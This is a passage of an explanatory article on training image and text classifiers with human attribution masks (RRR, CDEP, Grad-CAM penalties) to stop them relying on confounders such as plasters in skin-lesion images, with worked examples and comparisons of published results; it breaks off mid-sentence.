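# Right for the right reasons: training classifiers with human attribution masks, and what the masks cost

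## The problem: accurate classifiers that rely on the wrong features

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, or film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. It learns from labelled examples, and it can get those examples right for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. One remedy is training with attribution masks, which researchers also call machine learning from explanations. People mark the parts of each training input that should not matter, and training penalises the model to the extent that it relies on them.

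The usual example is a set of 21,654 skin lesion images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant, used in *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020). About half of the benign images, but none of the malignant ones, contain a coloured patch, something like a sticking plaster, beside the lesion. A network can therefore classify thousands of images correctly by detecting the patch and ignoring the lesion. Heatmaps in the paper show that an ordinary network gives the patch weight.

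The patch is a confounder, or shortcut. Such a feature predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task, and it stops predicting the label when conditions change. This would happen at a clinic that stuck patches beside suspicious moles.

Relying on patches also causes errors on images without one. If training gives the two classes equal weight, as it did in Rieger and colleagues' work, an image without a patch is twice as likely to be malignant as benign before the network considers the lesion, because half of the benign images have a patch and none of the malignant ones do. The network should therefore mistake many unpatched benign lesions for malignant ones. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), Heo, Piratla and colleagues trained an ordinary network that correctly classified 96.5% of benign images with a patch, 79.6% of malignant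 images, and only 55.9% of benign images without a patch, which is slightly better than chance.

Confounders need not be visible objects. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, cite a model described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015 that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The records showed better outcomes for patients with asthma because hospitals had given them better care. A hospital that used the model to set priorities would have taken that care away.

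### Why good scores do not reveal the fault

Ross and colleagues built a toy dataset in which two rules fit the training data equally well. Each image is a grid of 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In class 1, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ from each other; in class 2, neither is true. A network can classify every image correctly by checking only the corners or only the top row, so the labels give no reason to prefer either rule, and adding more images of the same kind would not change that. The network consistently learned the corner rule from different random starting points. One possible reason is that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since its three pixels can differ in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, while the corners can match in only 4.

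This condition is called underspecification. Heo and colleagues note that the common remedy is to collect more varied data from other sites and populations, but that this is often impractical in fields such as healthcare.

Ordinary checks miss the problem because practitioners compare settings on a validation set held back from the same data they train on. In the skin data, half of the benign images in the validation set also have patches, so a network that relies on patches does well on it. Ross and colleagues warn that validation accuracy can be a poor guide wherever training and validation data share a confounder. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, likewise warn of incorrect performance estimates.

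A confounder can also be too rare to affect the overall score. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted every negative example containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, so that the word became a sign of praise. Accuracy on test examples with that word fell to 47.5%, about the level of guessing, but the rule applied to fewer than 3.3% of cases.

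Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy alongside the average. They divide the test examples into groups, compute the accuracy in each and report the lowest. For ISIC, Heo and colleagues form the groups from the label and the presence of a patch, and their ordinary network scores 55.9% in the worst group against 77.3% on average. There are only three groups because the data contain no malignant lesions with a patch. The missing group is the one in which the shortcut would cause the network to miss cancers, so worst-group accuracy on ISIC can reflect only the false alarms that the shortcut causes.

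A gap between groups also doesn't prove that the network uses the confounder. Rieger and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Their ordinary network reached 0.93 on all test images and 0.87 on those without patches. A second network, trained without patched images, scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the same two sets. It could not have learned the shortcut, so most of the gap must have another source. Heo and colleagues suggest that patched images show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale and may simply be easier to classify.

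*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* recommends a better check, which is to train one model on the confounded data and another on clean data, then compare the two on clean data. By that standard, the patch lowered the AUC of Rieger and colleagues' network by about 0.01, even though the clean network had fewer images to learn from. This seems hard to reconcile with the 55.9% above, but both the networks and the measures differ. If the absence of a patch shifts the score of every unpatched image towards "malignant" by the same amount, the images keep their order and the AUC does not change, but many benign images cross the threshold and are misclassified.

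### Attributions and masks

To penalise a classifier's reliance on a feature, we have to measure that reliance. An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to the model's output. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature.

Suppose a classifier uses two features of a lesion image, where x₁ is the irregularity of the lesion's border and x₂ is 1 when a patch is in view and 0 otherwise. Its score is z = x₁ − 3x₂, and its predicted probability of malignancy is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A lesion with x₁ = 2 and a patch has z = −1 and p = 0.27. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), here about 0.20, so the input gradient is (0.20, −0.59). The gradient for the patch is three times as large as the gradient for the border, and its negative sign means that the patch lowers the predicted probability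 of malignancy. Without the patch, the same lesion's probability would be 0.88.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be too small to be informative far from the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one class to the other. In our example, a very irregular lesion with a patch, x₁ = 8, has a score of 5 and a probability of 0.993, and the gradient shrinks to (0.007, −0.020). The patch still has a weight of −3, but its attribution is about thirty times smaller.

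For an image, the input gradient has one value per pixel and colour channel, and people usually view it as a heatmap. Grad-CAM, another common attribution, uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. Each channel in that layer is a coarse map of where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and resizes the result to match the image.

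A reference mask has the same shape as the input, with a 1 for each feature that should be irrelevant and a 0 for each that should be relevant. If a paper uses the opposite convention, we replace its mask m with 1 − m. In the two-feature example, the mask is (0, 1). Multiplying it by the gradient entry by entry gives (0, −0.59), and training should shrink the second entry toward zero.

In practice, a 0 in a mask often means only that nobody objected to the feature. The ISIC masks, for example, cover only the patches, and Heo and colleagues point out that they do not capture every spurious correlation in those images.

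### The recurring test sets

Researchers test most methods in this field on the same few datasets. The oldest is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They put a 4 × 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training data, the square's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so it is 180 for a 3 and 80 for a 7. In the test data, the shade is random. The mask covers the square. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, whereas the same network scored 98% and 96% on plain MNIST.

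Later papers changed the data but kept the name. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in each of the four corners. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps a corner patch. Heo and colleagues fill half of the image with the decoy and randomly swap its side with the digit's, because they found that all methods did equally well on the earlier version. The table gives test accuracy for an ordinary network and for one trained with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty (RRR).

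| Source | Decoy | Ordinary training | With RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | square in one random corner | 55% | about 96% |
| Rieger and colleagues | patch in one random corner | 60.1% | 99.0% |
| *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* | squares in all four corners | 72.5% | – |
| Ghitu and colleagues | patch in one random corner | 63.9% | 92.2% |
| Heo and colleagues | half of the image | 15.1% | 72.5% |

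The same penalty scores from 72.5% to 99.0% on Decoy MNIST, so a result means little outside the paper that reports it. Even the versions that put the decoy in a corner are tested with different networks. The validation data can also differ. Heo and colleagues choose their settings on images whose decoys point to the wrong digit, which isn't possible when the confounder is unknown.

In the ISIC data, only the patched benign images have masks. The plant-leaf images come from *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) and show discs of sugar beet leaf on agar, a nutrient gel. Of the 2,410 samples, 504 are healthy and 1,906 come from plants inoculated with a fungus, though only about half of the inoculated samples have visible spots. A network reached 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, on hyperspectral images, which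 record many more wavelengths than the usual three colours. Grad-CAM maps showed that for inoculated samples the network focused on the agar, whose reflectance differed between the two classes. The mask is therefore 1 over the background and 0 over the leaf.

No leaf images without the confounder exist, so Schramowski and colleagues made some by painting over the background of the test images with an average colour. The uncorrected network scored 81% when that colour was the average of the background regions, but only 50%, which is chance, when it was the average of whole images. Some of that difference may come from how much the painted images differ from the training images, so small differences between methods on this dataset are hard to trust.

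Decoy IMDB applies the idea to text. Ghitu and colleagues took 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, and put the word "spielberg" in front of every positive training review and "jonah" in front of every negative one. They inserted one of the two words, chosen at random, at a random position in each test review. An ordinary network scored 50.0%, which is what a classifier that read only the inserted word would get. A few papers also use Salient ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs with the core and spurious regions marked.

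### Two precursors

Both parts of the method are older than the datasets. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) wanted a network whose output would not change when its input changed slightly, because they expected it to do better on new data. They added a penalty to the training objective that depends on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The penalty treats all features alike, which is equivalent to using a mask of all 1s.

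The idea of having people mark the relevant evidence comes from text classification. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to supply each label and highlight the evidence for it. These highlights, called rationales, were meant to help classifiers learn from fewer examples. Ross and colleagues (2017) combined human annotation with a penalty on input gradients that applies only where an annotation marks the input as irrelevant.

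## Writing the penalty on input gradients and setting its strength

Ross and colleagues' method, RRR, changes only the loss, not the network or the data. The loss is the number that training lowers by adjusting the network's weights. Heo and colleagues call the method Grad-Reg, short for gradient regularisation.

### The three terms of the loss

The loss has this form:

loss = Σₙ −log pₙ(yₙ) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (mₙⱼ · ∂Sₙ/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

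The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for wrong or low-confidence predictions. For each example n, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class yₙ. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693. The last term is weight decay, which penalizes the square of every weight θᵢ and doesn't involve the masks. Ross and colleagues set λ₂, its coefficient, to 0.0001.

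The middle term is the attribution penalty, and λ₁ sets its strength. Sₙ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes for example n, and ∂Sₙ/∂xₙⱼ is its derivative with respect to feature j. The penalty includes this derivative when the mask entry mₙⱼ is 1 and omits it when mₙⱼ is 0. Because the derivative is squared, the penalty on a masked feature is the same whether the feature raises or lowers the output. An unannotated example gets a mask of all 0s and adds nothing to the term, so annotated and unannotated examples can share a training set.

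In the lesion example of the previous section, the input gradient was the derivative of a probability. Ross and colleagues differentiate log-probabilities instead because these performed best in practice. They sum them over the classes because this gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the decision boundary.

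The algebra suggests that a penalty on the gradient of S has the further advantage of staying large when the model is confident, as it usually is on training examples late in training. With two classes, S = log p + log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the score z is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The gradient for a feature with weight w is therefore (1 − 2p)w, whereas the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w. In the lesion example, the patch had a weight of −3, and a very irregular border shrank its probability gradient from −0.59 to −0.020. The same border changes the gradient of S from −1.39 to 2.96.

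RRR differs slightly from Drucker and Le Cun's penalty even with a mask of all 1s. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, recovers their penalty by differentiating the prediction loss instead of S. With two classes, that gradient is (1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the correct class, so it shrinks toward zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct class.

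### Why the penalty is soft, one-sided and specific to each example

Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients on the relevant features because these gradients should often be small for inputs far from the decision boundary, and because nobody knows in advance how large they should be elsewhere. For an irrelevant feature, the target gradient is zero. A reward also would not stop a network from using the lesion and the patch together.

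Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, later tried both options with Grad-CAM as the attribution. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which puts the decoy squares on small pictures of clothing, an ordinary network scored 58.3%. Penalising Grad-CAM values over the square raised the score to 78.6%, while fitting the Grad-CAM map to the relevant pixels left it at 58.2%. On Decoy MNIST the two methods scored 97.4% and 96.6%, so the advantage of penalising depends on the data.

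A more drastic remedy would be to delete whatever the mask covers. Ross and colleagues kept the masked features because masks can be imprecise, even when people draw them. If a mask covers the edge of a lesion by mistake, deletion destroys that evidence. Under a penalty, using the evidence adds to the loss, but the network can still use it if doing so reduces cross-entropy enough. They also preferred a penalty to training on altered copies of the inputs, because someone would have to decide how to alter the masked features for each kind of data.

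Each example has its own mask because a feature can matter in one input and not in another. The position of the patches varies between ISIC images, so a pixel that shows sticking plaster in one image may show skin or lesion in another. A single list of forbidden features makes sense mainly for tables, where a column has the same meaning in every row.

### A worked example

Suppose a logistic model with score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predicts the probability p that a lesion is benign. The feature x₁ measures how regular the lesion's border is, and x₂ is 1 when a patch is in view. The mask is (0, 1), so the only gradient in the penalty is (1 − 2p)w₂.

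Suppose the model gives a patched benign lesion a 0.9 probability of being benign, and the weight on the patch is 2. The penalised gradient is (1 − 2 × 0.9) × 2 = −1.6, and its square is 2.56. At a strength of 1,000, which Ross and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the penalty is 2,560, while the cross-entropy is 0.105. Training can reduce the penalty in two ways.

| State of the model | p | w₂ | Penalty at λ₁ = 1,000 | Cross-entropy | Total |
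|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the patch | 0.9 | 2 | 2,560 | 0.105 | 2,560.105 |
| Relies on the border | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.169 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Training can lower the penalty in the intended way, by shrinking w₂ so that the score comes from the border. It can also move p to 0.5, where 1 − 2p is zero and the penalty vanishes whatever the weight on the patch. The patch can still affect the prediction there. If w₂ is 2 and the patched lesion has a score of 0, removing the patch lowers the score to −2 and the probability of being benign from 0.5 to 0.12. A penalty of zero on a training example therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores the masked feature.

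Training can drift towards guessing even though guessing has the higher total in the table. At the starting point, the derivative of the penalty with respect to z is 4 × 1,000 × 2² × 0.8 × 0.09 = 1,152, while that of the cross-entropy is −0.1, so gradient descent lowers the score, partly by lowering w₁, the weight on the unmasked border. Heo and colleagues similarly observed that the penalty tends to smooth the whole of a neural network, because reducing the attributions everywhere also reduces them inside the mask.

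In the logistic model, setting w₂ to zero removes the penalty at any strength, so the good solution is always available. A neural network has no single weight for the patch. The same filters process both patch and lesion pixels, so reducing sensitivity to one without the other is harder, while flattening the output remains easy. This is probably why too strong a penalty leaves the model guessing. When Ross and colleagues raised λ₁ so far that the cross-entropy became negligible, their model did no better than chance.

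The escape exists with any number of classes. For K classes with scores zₖ and probabilities pₖ, the gradient of S is Σₖ (1 − Kpₖ) ∂zₖ/∂x, which is zero when every class has probability 1/K. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) describes a similar problem with defences against adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Some of these defences shrink the gradients while also pushing the outputs towards equal probabilities, and the network gains no real protection.

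Their own experiments show that a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. They penalised input gradients without a mask on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The error on unaltered images rose from 4.4% without the penalty to 8.0% at a strength of 0.1 and 20.3% at a strength of 1. A mask that covers only a small patch should reduce accuracy less, because it leaves most gradients unpenalised.

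### The gradient of a gradient

Gradient descent uses the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The RRR loss already contains a derivative with respect to the input, so training has to differentiate twice. In the logistic model, one can differentiate (1 − 2p)w₂ by hand, noting that it depends on w₂ directly and on both weights through p. For a deep network, software computes the second derivatives by double backpropagation.

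An ordinary training step runs the input forward through the layers to get an output, then runs backward to find how each weight affected the loss. Double backpropagation runs forward, then backward all the way to the input, which gives the input gradient. It then differentiates through those two passes as one long computation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth.

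Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate the computation in a training step by counting matrix multiplications, which are most of the work in a fully connected network. An ordinary step through L layers takes about 3L: L to compute the output, L to carry the error signal back and L to compute the gradients of the weights. With a penalty on input gradients, the forward and backward passes take 2L, and differentiating through them takes twice as many, 4L, for a total of 6L, or double the ordinary step.

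The measured increase in training time can be much larger. When Friedrich and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, training took 96 seconds without the penalty and 492 seconds with it, about five times as long. Karakida and colleagues caution that real running times depend heavily on hardware and software.

Memory is often the tighter limit. The computer has to keep the results of both passes until the second differentiation is finished, and Rieger and colleagues put the memory needed at more than double that of ordinary training. The penalty also removes some of the efficiency gained by fine-tuning, which freezes the early layers of an existing network and trains only the last few. Ordinary fine-tuning can stop the backward pass at the frozen layers, but computing an input gradient means continuing through them to the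 pixels.

These limits affected one of the best-known negative results for RRR. On the ISIC images, Rieger and colleagues could fit only 16 images into a batch and used a learning rate of 0.00001, since higher rates made the loss numerically undefined. They could not search widely for better settings. On images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 with ordinary training and 0.75 with RRR. On all test images, it fell from 0.93 to 0.86. They concluded that penalising gradients does not help with features made up of many pixels and even hinders the learning of relevant ones. Unsuitable settings could also explain the drop. Friedrich and colleagues used the same type of network and batch size, and saw accuracy on unpatched images barely change, from 88.4% to 88.1%.

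Finlay and Oberman compute the penalty faster by approximating the size of the gradient with a finite difference. They take a small step h from the image in the direction of the gradient, measure how much the loss changes, divide the change by h and square the result. Because they treat the direction as fixed, training needs two ordinary backward passes and no double backpropagation. In their tests this was about 10% faster on networks of the size used for MNIST and about 50% faster on those for CIFAR-10.

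On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, their penalty lengthened training from 20 hours to about 33. The shortcut should carry over to RRR, since a step along the masked part of the gradient of S measures the size of that part. If the step is too large, however, the approximation is less accurate because it measures the function's curvature as well as its slope.

### Results with full masks

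Ross and colleagues tested the loss on a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. One of their datasets, Iris-Cancer, pairs 50 flowers from each of two iris species with 50 breast tumours from each of two classes. Each of the 100 rows has 34 features, four measured on the flower and the rest on the tumour, and the flower's species identifies the tumour's class.

Over 350 random splits into training and test rows, the ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy. Removing the four flower measurements from the test rows lowered its accuracy to 81% and made it vary more from split to split. When the mask covered those measurements in every training row, the network's accuracy was almost identical with and without them. Deleting the four columns before training would have achieved this too, because the mask is the same for every row. Iris-Cancer therefore tests whether the penalty can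 have the same effect as deletion when deletion is possible.

Decoy MNIST is a harder test, since the grey square can sit in any corner. A mask over the square in every training image raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the same level the network reaches on plain MNIST. In the toy images with two valid rules, masks over the corners made the network learn the top-row rule, which it had never learned by itself. Masks on a small fraction of the examples were enough to do this.

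Masks can also reduce the amount of data a network needs. In the toy task, the ordinary network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy, while a network trained with masks over everything except the corners needed fewer than 100. But the gain depends on which rule the masks leave available. Masks over the corners alone lowered accuracy until the training set was fairly large, probably because the remaining rule is harder to learn.

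Friedrich and colleagues repeated the Decoy MNIST test with a convolutional network. RRR raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same score as a network trained on images without decoys. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, RRR raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% without decoys. So full recovery is repeatable when researchers have added the confounder themselves and know exactly where it is. The unchanged accuracy on ISIC is harder to interpret, because the patch may reduce the network's overall accuracy only slightly to begin with.

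### Setting the strength

People normally tune a hyperparameter by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the highest validation accuracy. If the validation data contain the same confounder as the training data, this search would favour a weak penalty or none.

Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy have roughly equal magnitudes, which requires no clean data. The reasoning is that a penalty much smaller than the cross-entropy cannot move training away from the shortcut, while a much larger one keeps the model from learning enough from the labels. In their experiments, test accuracy was highest when the two terms were similar, and a difference of a factor of ten between them had no significant effect.

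The rule doesn't specify when in training to compare the terms, though the plot that supports it uses their initial values. If the logistic model has just begun training, with p = 0.55 and w₂ = 0.1, the squared gradient is 0.0001 and the cross-entropy is 0.598. The terms are then equal at a strength of about 6,000, and 1,000 is within the tolerated factor of ten. If the model has already learned the shortcut, with p = 0.9 and w₂ = 2, the terms are equal at a strength of only 0.04, which is smaller by a factor of more than 100,000.

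This becomes a practical problem when someone discovers a confounder in a trained model and wants to correct it without starting again. Friedrich and colleagues had trouble training in such cases, where the two terms were far apart. They found that capping the penalty kept training stable at high strengths for some related methods, and they suggest a lower learning rate as an alternative.

The penalty and the cross-entropy can also be equal while the model still uses the confounder. With a cross-entropy of 0.105, a strength of 1,000 makes them equal when the masked gradient is 0.01. A strength of 0.04 makes them equal when the gradient is 1.6, the value for the model that relies on the patch. The toy images show that partial reliance is common. As Ross and colleagues raised the strength and the number of masked examples, the network shifted gradually from the corners to the top row, using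 a mixture of both rules over a wide range.

One cannot copy the strength from another paper, because it depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the same network function has gradients 255 times smaller and a penalty about 65,000 times smaller. The strength also depends on how many examples have masks. When only a tenth of them do, the penalty is summed over a tenth as many examples while the cross-entropy still covers them all, so keeping the same balance between the two terms requires a strength about ten times as high.

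Friedrich and colleagues avoided the problem by trying strengths from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and keeping the one with the highest test accuracy on each dataset, which was 10 for Decoy MNIST and 100 for Decoy Fashion-MNIST. Their scores therefore reflect a well-chosen strength, and someone without clean test data may do worse. But of the methods they compared, RRR was the most stable across that range, which makes a rough choice less risky.

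## Choosing which attribution to constrain

The RRR loss penalises the part of an attribution that falls inside the mask, and it works with any attribution that can be differentiated during training. Researchers have tried alternatives to input gradients because input gradients have two drawbacks. An input gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while a sticking plaster is a large block of pixels that appear or disappear together. Penalising input gradients also requires double backpropagation, which is slow and needs a lot of memory.

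### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), penalises the contribution of a whole group of features at once. For a chosen group, such as all the pixels of a patch, contextual decomposition splits the network's score for each class into a sum of two parts. The first, β, is the contribution of the group, including the effects of combinations of features within it. The second, γ, is everything else.

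The split starts at the input, where β holds the group's pixel values and γ holds all the others. Each layer then transforms both parts. A linear layer multiplies each part by its weights and divides any constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, needs a convention because the ReLU of a sum is not the sum of the ReLUs. Contextual decomposition applies the ReLU to β alone and gives γ the rest of the unit's true output.

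Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(3x₂ − x₁) as evidence for "benign", where x₁ is the irregularity of the lesion's border and x₂ is 1 when a patch is in view. For a patched lesion with x₁ = 2, β is 3 and γ is −2 before the ReLU, and the unit outputs 1. After the ReLU, β is still 3 and γ is 1 − 3 = −2.

If the border is more irregular, with x₁ = 4, the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0. The input gradient for the patch is also zero, so if the patch affects the output only through this unit, RRR applies no penalty for this image. Contextual decomposition gives β = 3 and γ = −3, so CDEP still reduces the weight on the patch, and that weight affects predictions for lesions with smoother borders.

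The loss adds this contribution to the cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σₙ Σ_G |β(xₙ, G) − t(n, G)|

Here G runs over the groups marked in example n, and t is the contribution the group should have, which is zero for a patch. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over the classes. Before the comparison, Rieger and colleagues pass the scores through a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, to put the contributions and targets on a common scale.

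A network can compute β and γ in a forward pass that carries two sets of numbers instead of one. Training needs only an ordinary backward pass, with no second derivatives. The backward pass can also stop at frozen layers, so CDEP keeps the computational savings of fine-tuning, which RRR loses.

Without frozen layers, CDEP can take more time and memory than RRR. When Rieger and colleagues trained a small network on Decoy MNIST, a pass through the data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 seconds with RRR and 17.1 seconds with CDEP. Peak memory was 0.046 gigabytes with RRR and 0.068 gigabytes with CDEP.

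### What CDEP achieved

For the ISIC skin images, Rieger and colleagues trained only the last, fully connected layers of VGG-16, a 16-layer network already trained on everyday photographs. They made the patch masks automatically with a colour rule. CDEP raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 on test images without patches and from 0.93 to 0.94 on all test images, whereas RRR lowered both.

The gap between CDEP and RRR is large, but memory limits restricted RRR to small batches and little tuning. A network trained without any patched images is a more useful comparison, and it reached 0.88 on unpatched images. The masks therefore gained about 0.01 over a remedy that requires only knowing which images contain a patch. Each figure averages three runs, so this gain is weak evidence for masks.

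CDEP left another shortcut in place. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, probably because doctors want a size reference when they suspect cancer. Both the ordinary network and the CDEP network learned to use these measures as a cue. The masks covered only patches, so nothing in the loss discouraged this.

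ColorMNIST is a clearer example of a problem that contextual decomposition can address and input gradients cannot. In the training images, each digit has its own colour, and the test images invert the colours. An ordinary network scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it relied on colours that no longer matched the digits. A mask over part of the image cannot help, since a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

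Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of single pixels. A single pixel has a colour but no shape, since a shape is a relation between pixels. If no pixel may contribute on its own, the network has to use combinations of pixels. Penalising every pixel of every image would take too long, so for each batch they sampled pixels from places where digits usually have ink.

This penalty raised test accuracy to only 31.0%, though RRR stayed at 0.2%. Accuracy rose with the strength of the penalty. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would have removed the confounder. The approach would be more useful for a colour or texture cue that can't be removed beforehand.

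On Decoy MNIST, where the confounder occupies its own region of the image, the two methods performed similarly, with accuracies of 97.2% for CDEP and 99.0% for RRR.

CDEP also works on text. Rieger and colleagues inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones, then trained an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time. On unaltered reviews, accuracy was 56.6% without a penalty and 75.4% with CDEP. When "he" and "she" indicated the class instead, CDEP raised accuracy on sentences containing those words from 64.2% to 78.0%. They reported no RRR results for text, so these gains do not show which of the two attributions is better.

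The target contribution can be nonzero. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and encouraged it to give more weight to race and its interactions because other features, such as age, are distributed differently among black and white defendants. Among black defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the model would have jailed fell from 0.47 to 0.39. For white defendants it fell from 0.22 to 0.20, and overall accuracy rose slightly.

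### Why published rankings of CDEP and RRR disagree

Two later groups compared CDEP and RRR and got a different ranking. The table gives AUC for the first row and percentages for the rest.

| Comparison | Test and measure | Ordinary | RRR | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | ISIC without patches, AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Rieger and colleagues | ColorMNIST, accuracy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31.0 |
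| Rieger and colleagues | Decoy MNIST, accuracy | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Decoy MNIST, accuracy | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Decoy Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 58.3 | 89.4 | 76.7 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | ISIC without patches, accuracy | 88.4 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| Heo and colleagues | Decoy MNIST, worst group | 10.5 | 46.2 | 10.0 |
| Heo and colleagues | Plant leaves, worst group | 54.8 | 68.2 | 54.2 |
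| Heo and colleagues | ISIC, worst group | 55.9 | 60.2 | 60.9 |

In the comparison by Heo and colleagues, CDEP did worse than RRR and no better than ordinary training on two of the three datasets. On the plant leaves, its score also varied by about 25 points between runs. They write that CDEP failed to surpass RRR on ISIC too, but CDEP scored slightly higher in their results. Scores on ISIC varied by 3 to 7 points between runs, so the two methods are level there.

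The networks differ because Heo and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, in order to treat all methods alike. These networks were small, with four convolutional layers for ISIC and the leaves. Heo and colleagues suggest that CDEP needs a pretrained network to estimate the contribution of the masked features. This is plausible, because a pretrained network's filters already respond differently to plaster and skin, while the contributions in an untrained network are close to arbitrary.

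The data differ as well. In Heo and colleagues' half-image decoy, many more pixels reveal the label than in Rieger and colleagues' corner patch.

Tuning probably favoured RRR in the later comparison. Heo and colleagues tried the same four penalty strengths for RRR and CDEP, but they also tried four strengths of weight decay only for RRR. They found that a gradient penalty needs a strongly smoothed model to work, and weight decay provides that smoothing.

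The choice of measure matters most for ISIC, because worst-group accuracy depends on the network's decision boundary between benign and malignant, and AUC does not. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, both penalties moved that boundary, which reduced false alarms but caused more missed cancers. Accuracy on unpatched benign images rose from 55.9% to 67.1% with RRR and 72.1% with CDEP, while accuracy on malignant images fell from 79.6% to 63.2% with RRR and 62.2% with CDEP.

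In Friedrich and colleagues' tests on ISIC, RRR and CDEP scored almost the same, and neither improved on ordinary training. This supports the earlier suggestion that poor settings caused RRR's AUC of 0.75. RRR matched or beat CDEP in all the table's other comparisons on confounders with a fixed shape and place. CDEP's clear advantage is on ColorMNIST.

Friedrich and colleagues also raise a more serious doubt about CDEP. They trained each method with arbitrary masks, which should leave accuracy unchanged if the method works by removing the confounder. On Decoy MNIST, CDEP gained 17.8 points with arbitrary masks and 18.2 with correct ones, while RRR gained 3.3 and 19.9. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, CDEP gained 12.2 and 18.4 points, while RRR gained 1.4 and 31.1. Most of CDEP's improvement in these tests seems to come from a general effect of the penalty on training rather than from the information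 in the masks.

### Grad-CAM and attention maps

Schramowski and colleagues, who found the agar confounder in the leaf images, proposed using Grad-CAM in the RRR loss. The penalty is the squared value of the Grad-CAM map inside the mask. Since Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, training doesn't have to propagate them back to the pixels.

The drawback of Grad-CAM is its low resolution. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces a 14 × 14 map, so each cell represents 16 × 16 pixels. When a confounder touches the object, one cell can cover both, and the penalty cannot separate them. This may partly explain why penalising Grad-CAM recovered less accuracy than RRR on Decoy Fashion-MNIST.

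Penalising one kind of map also leaves much of the decoy signal in other kinds. Friedrich and colleagues scored, as a percentage, how strongly several attribution methods highlighted the decoy square in Decoy MNIST. A Grad-CAM penalty cut the Grad-CAM score from 38.7 to 1.5 but the input-gradient score only from 23.1 to 11.9. RRR cut the input-gradient score to 0.0 and the Grad-CAM score to 13.3.

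Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, also constrain Grad-CAM maps, which they call the model's attention. Their loss rewards the relevant region as well as penalising the rest:

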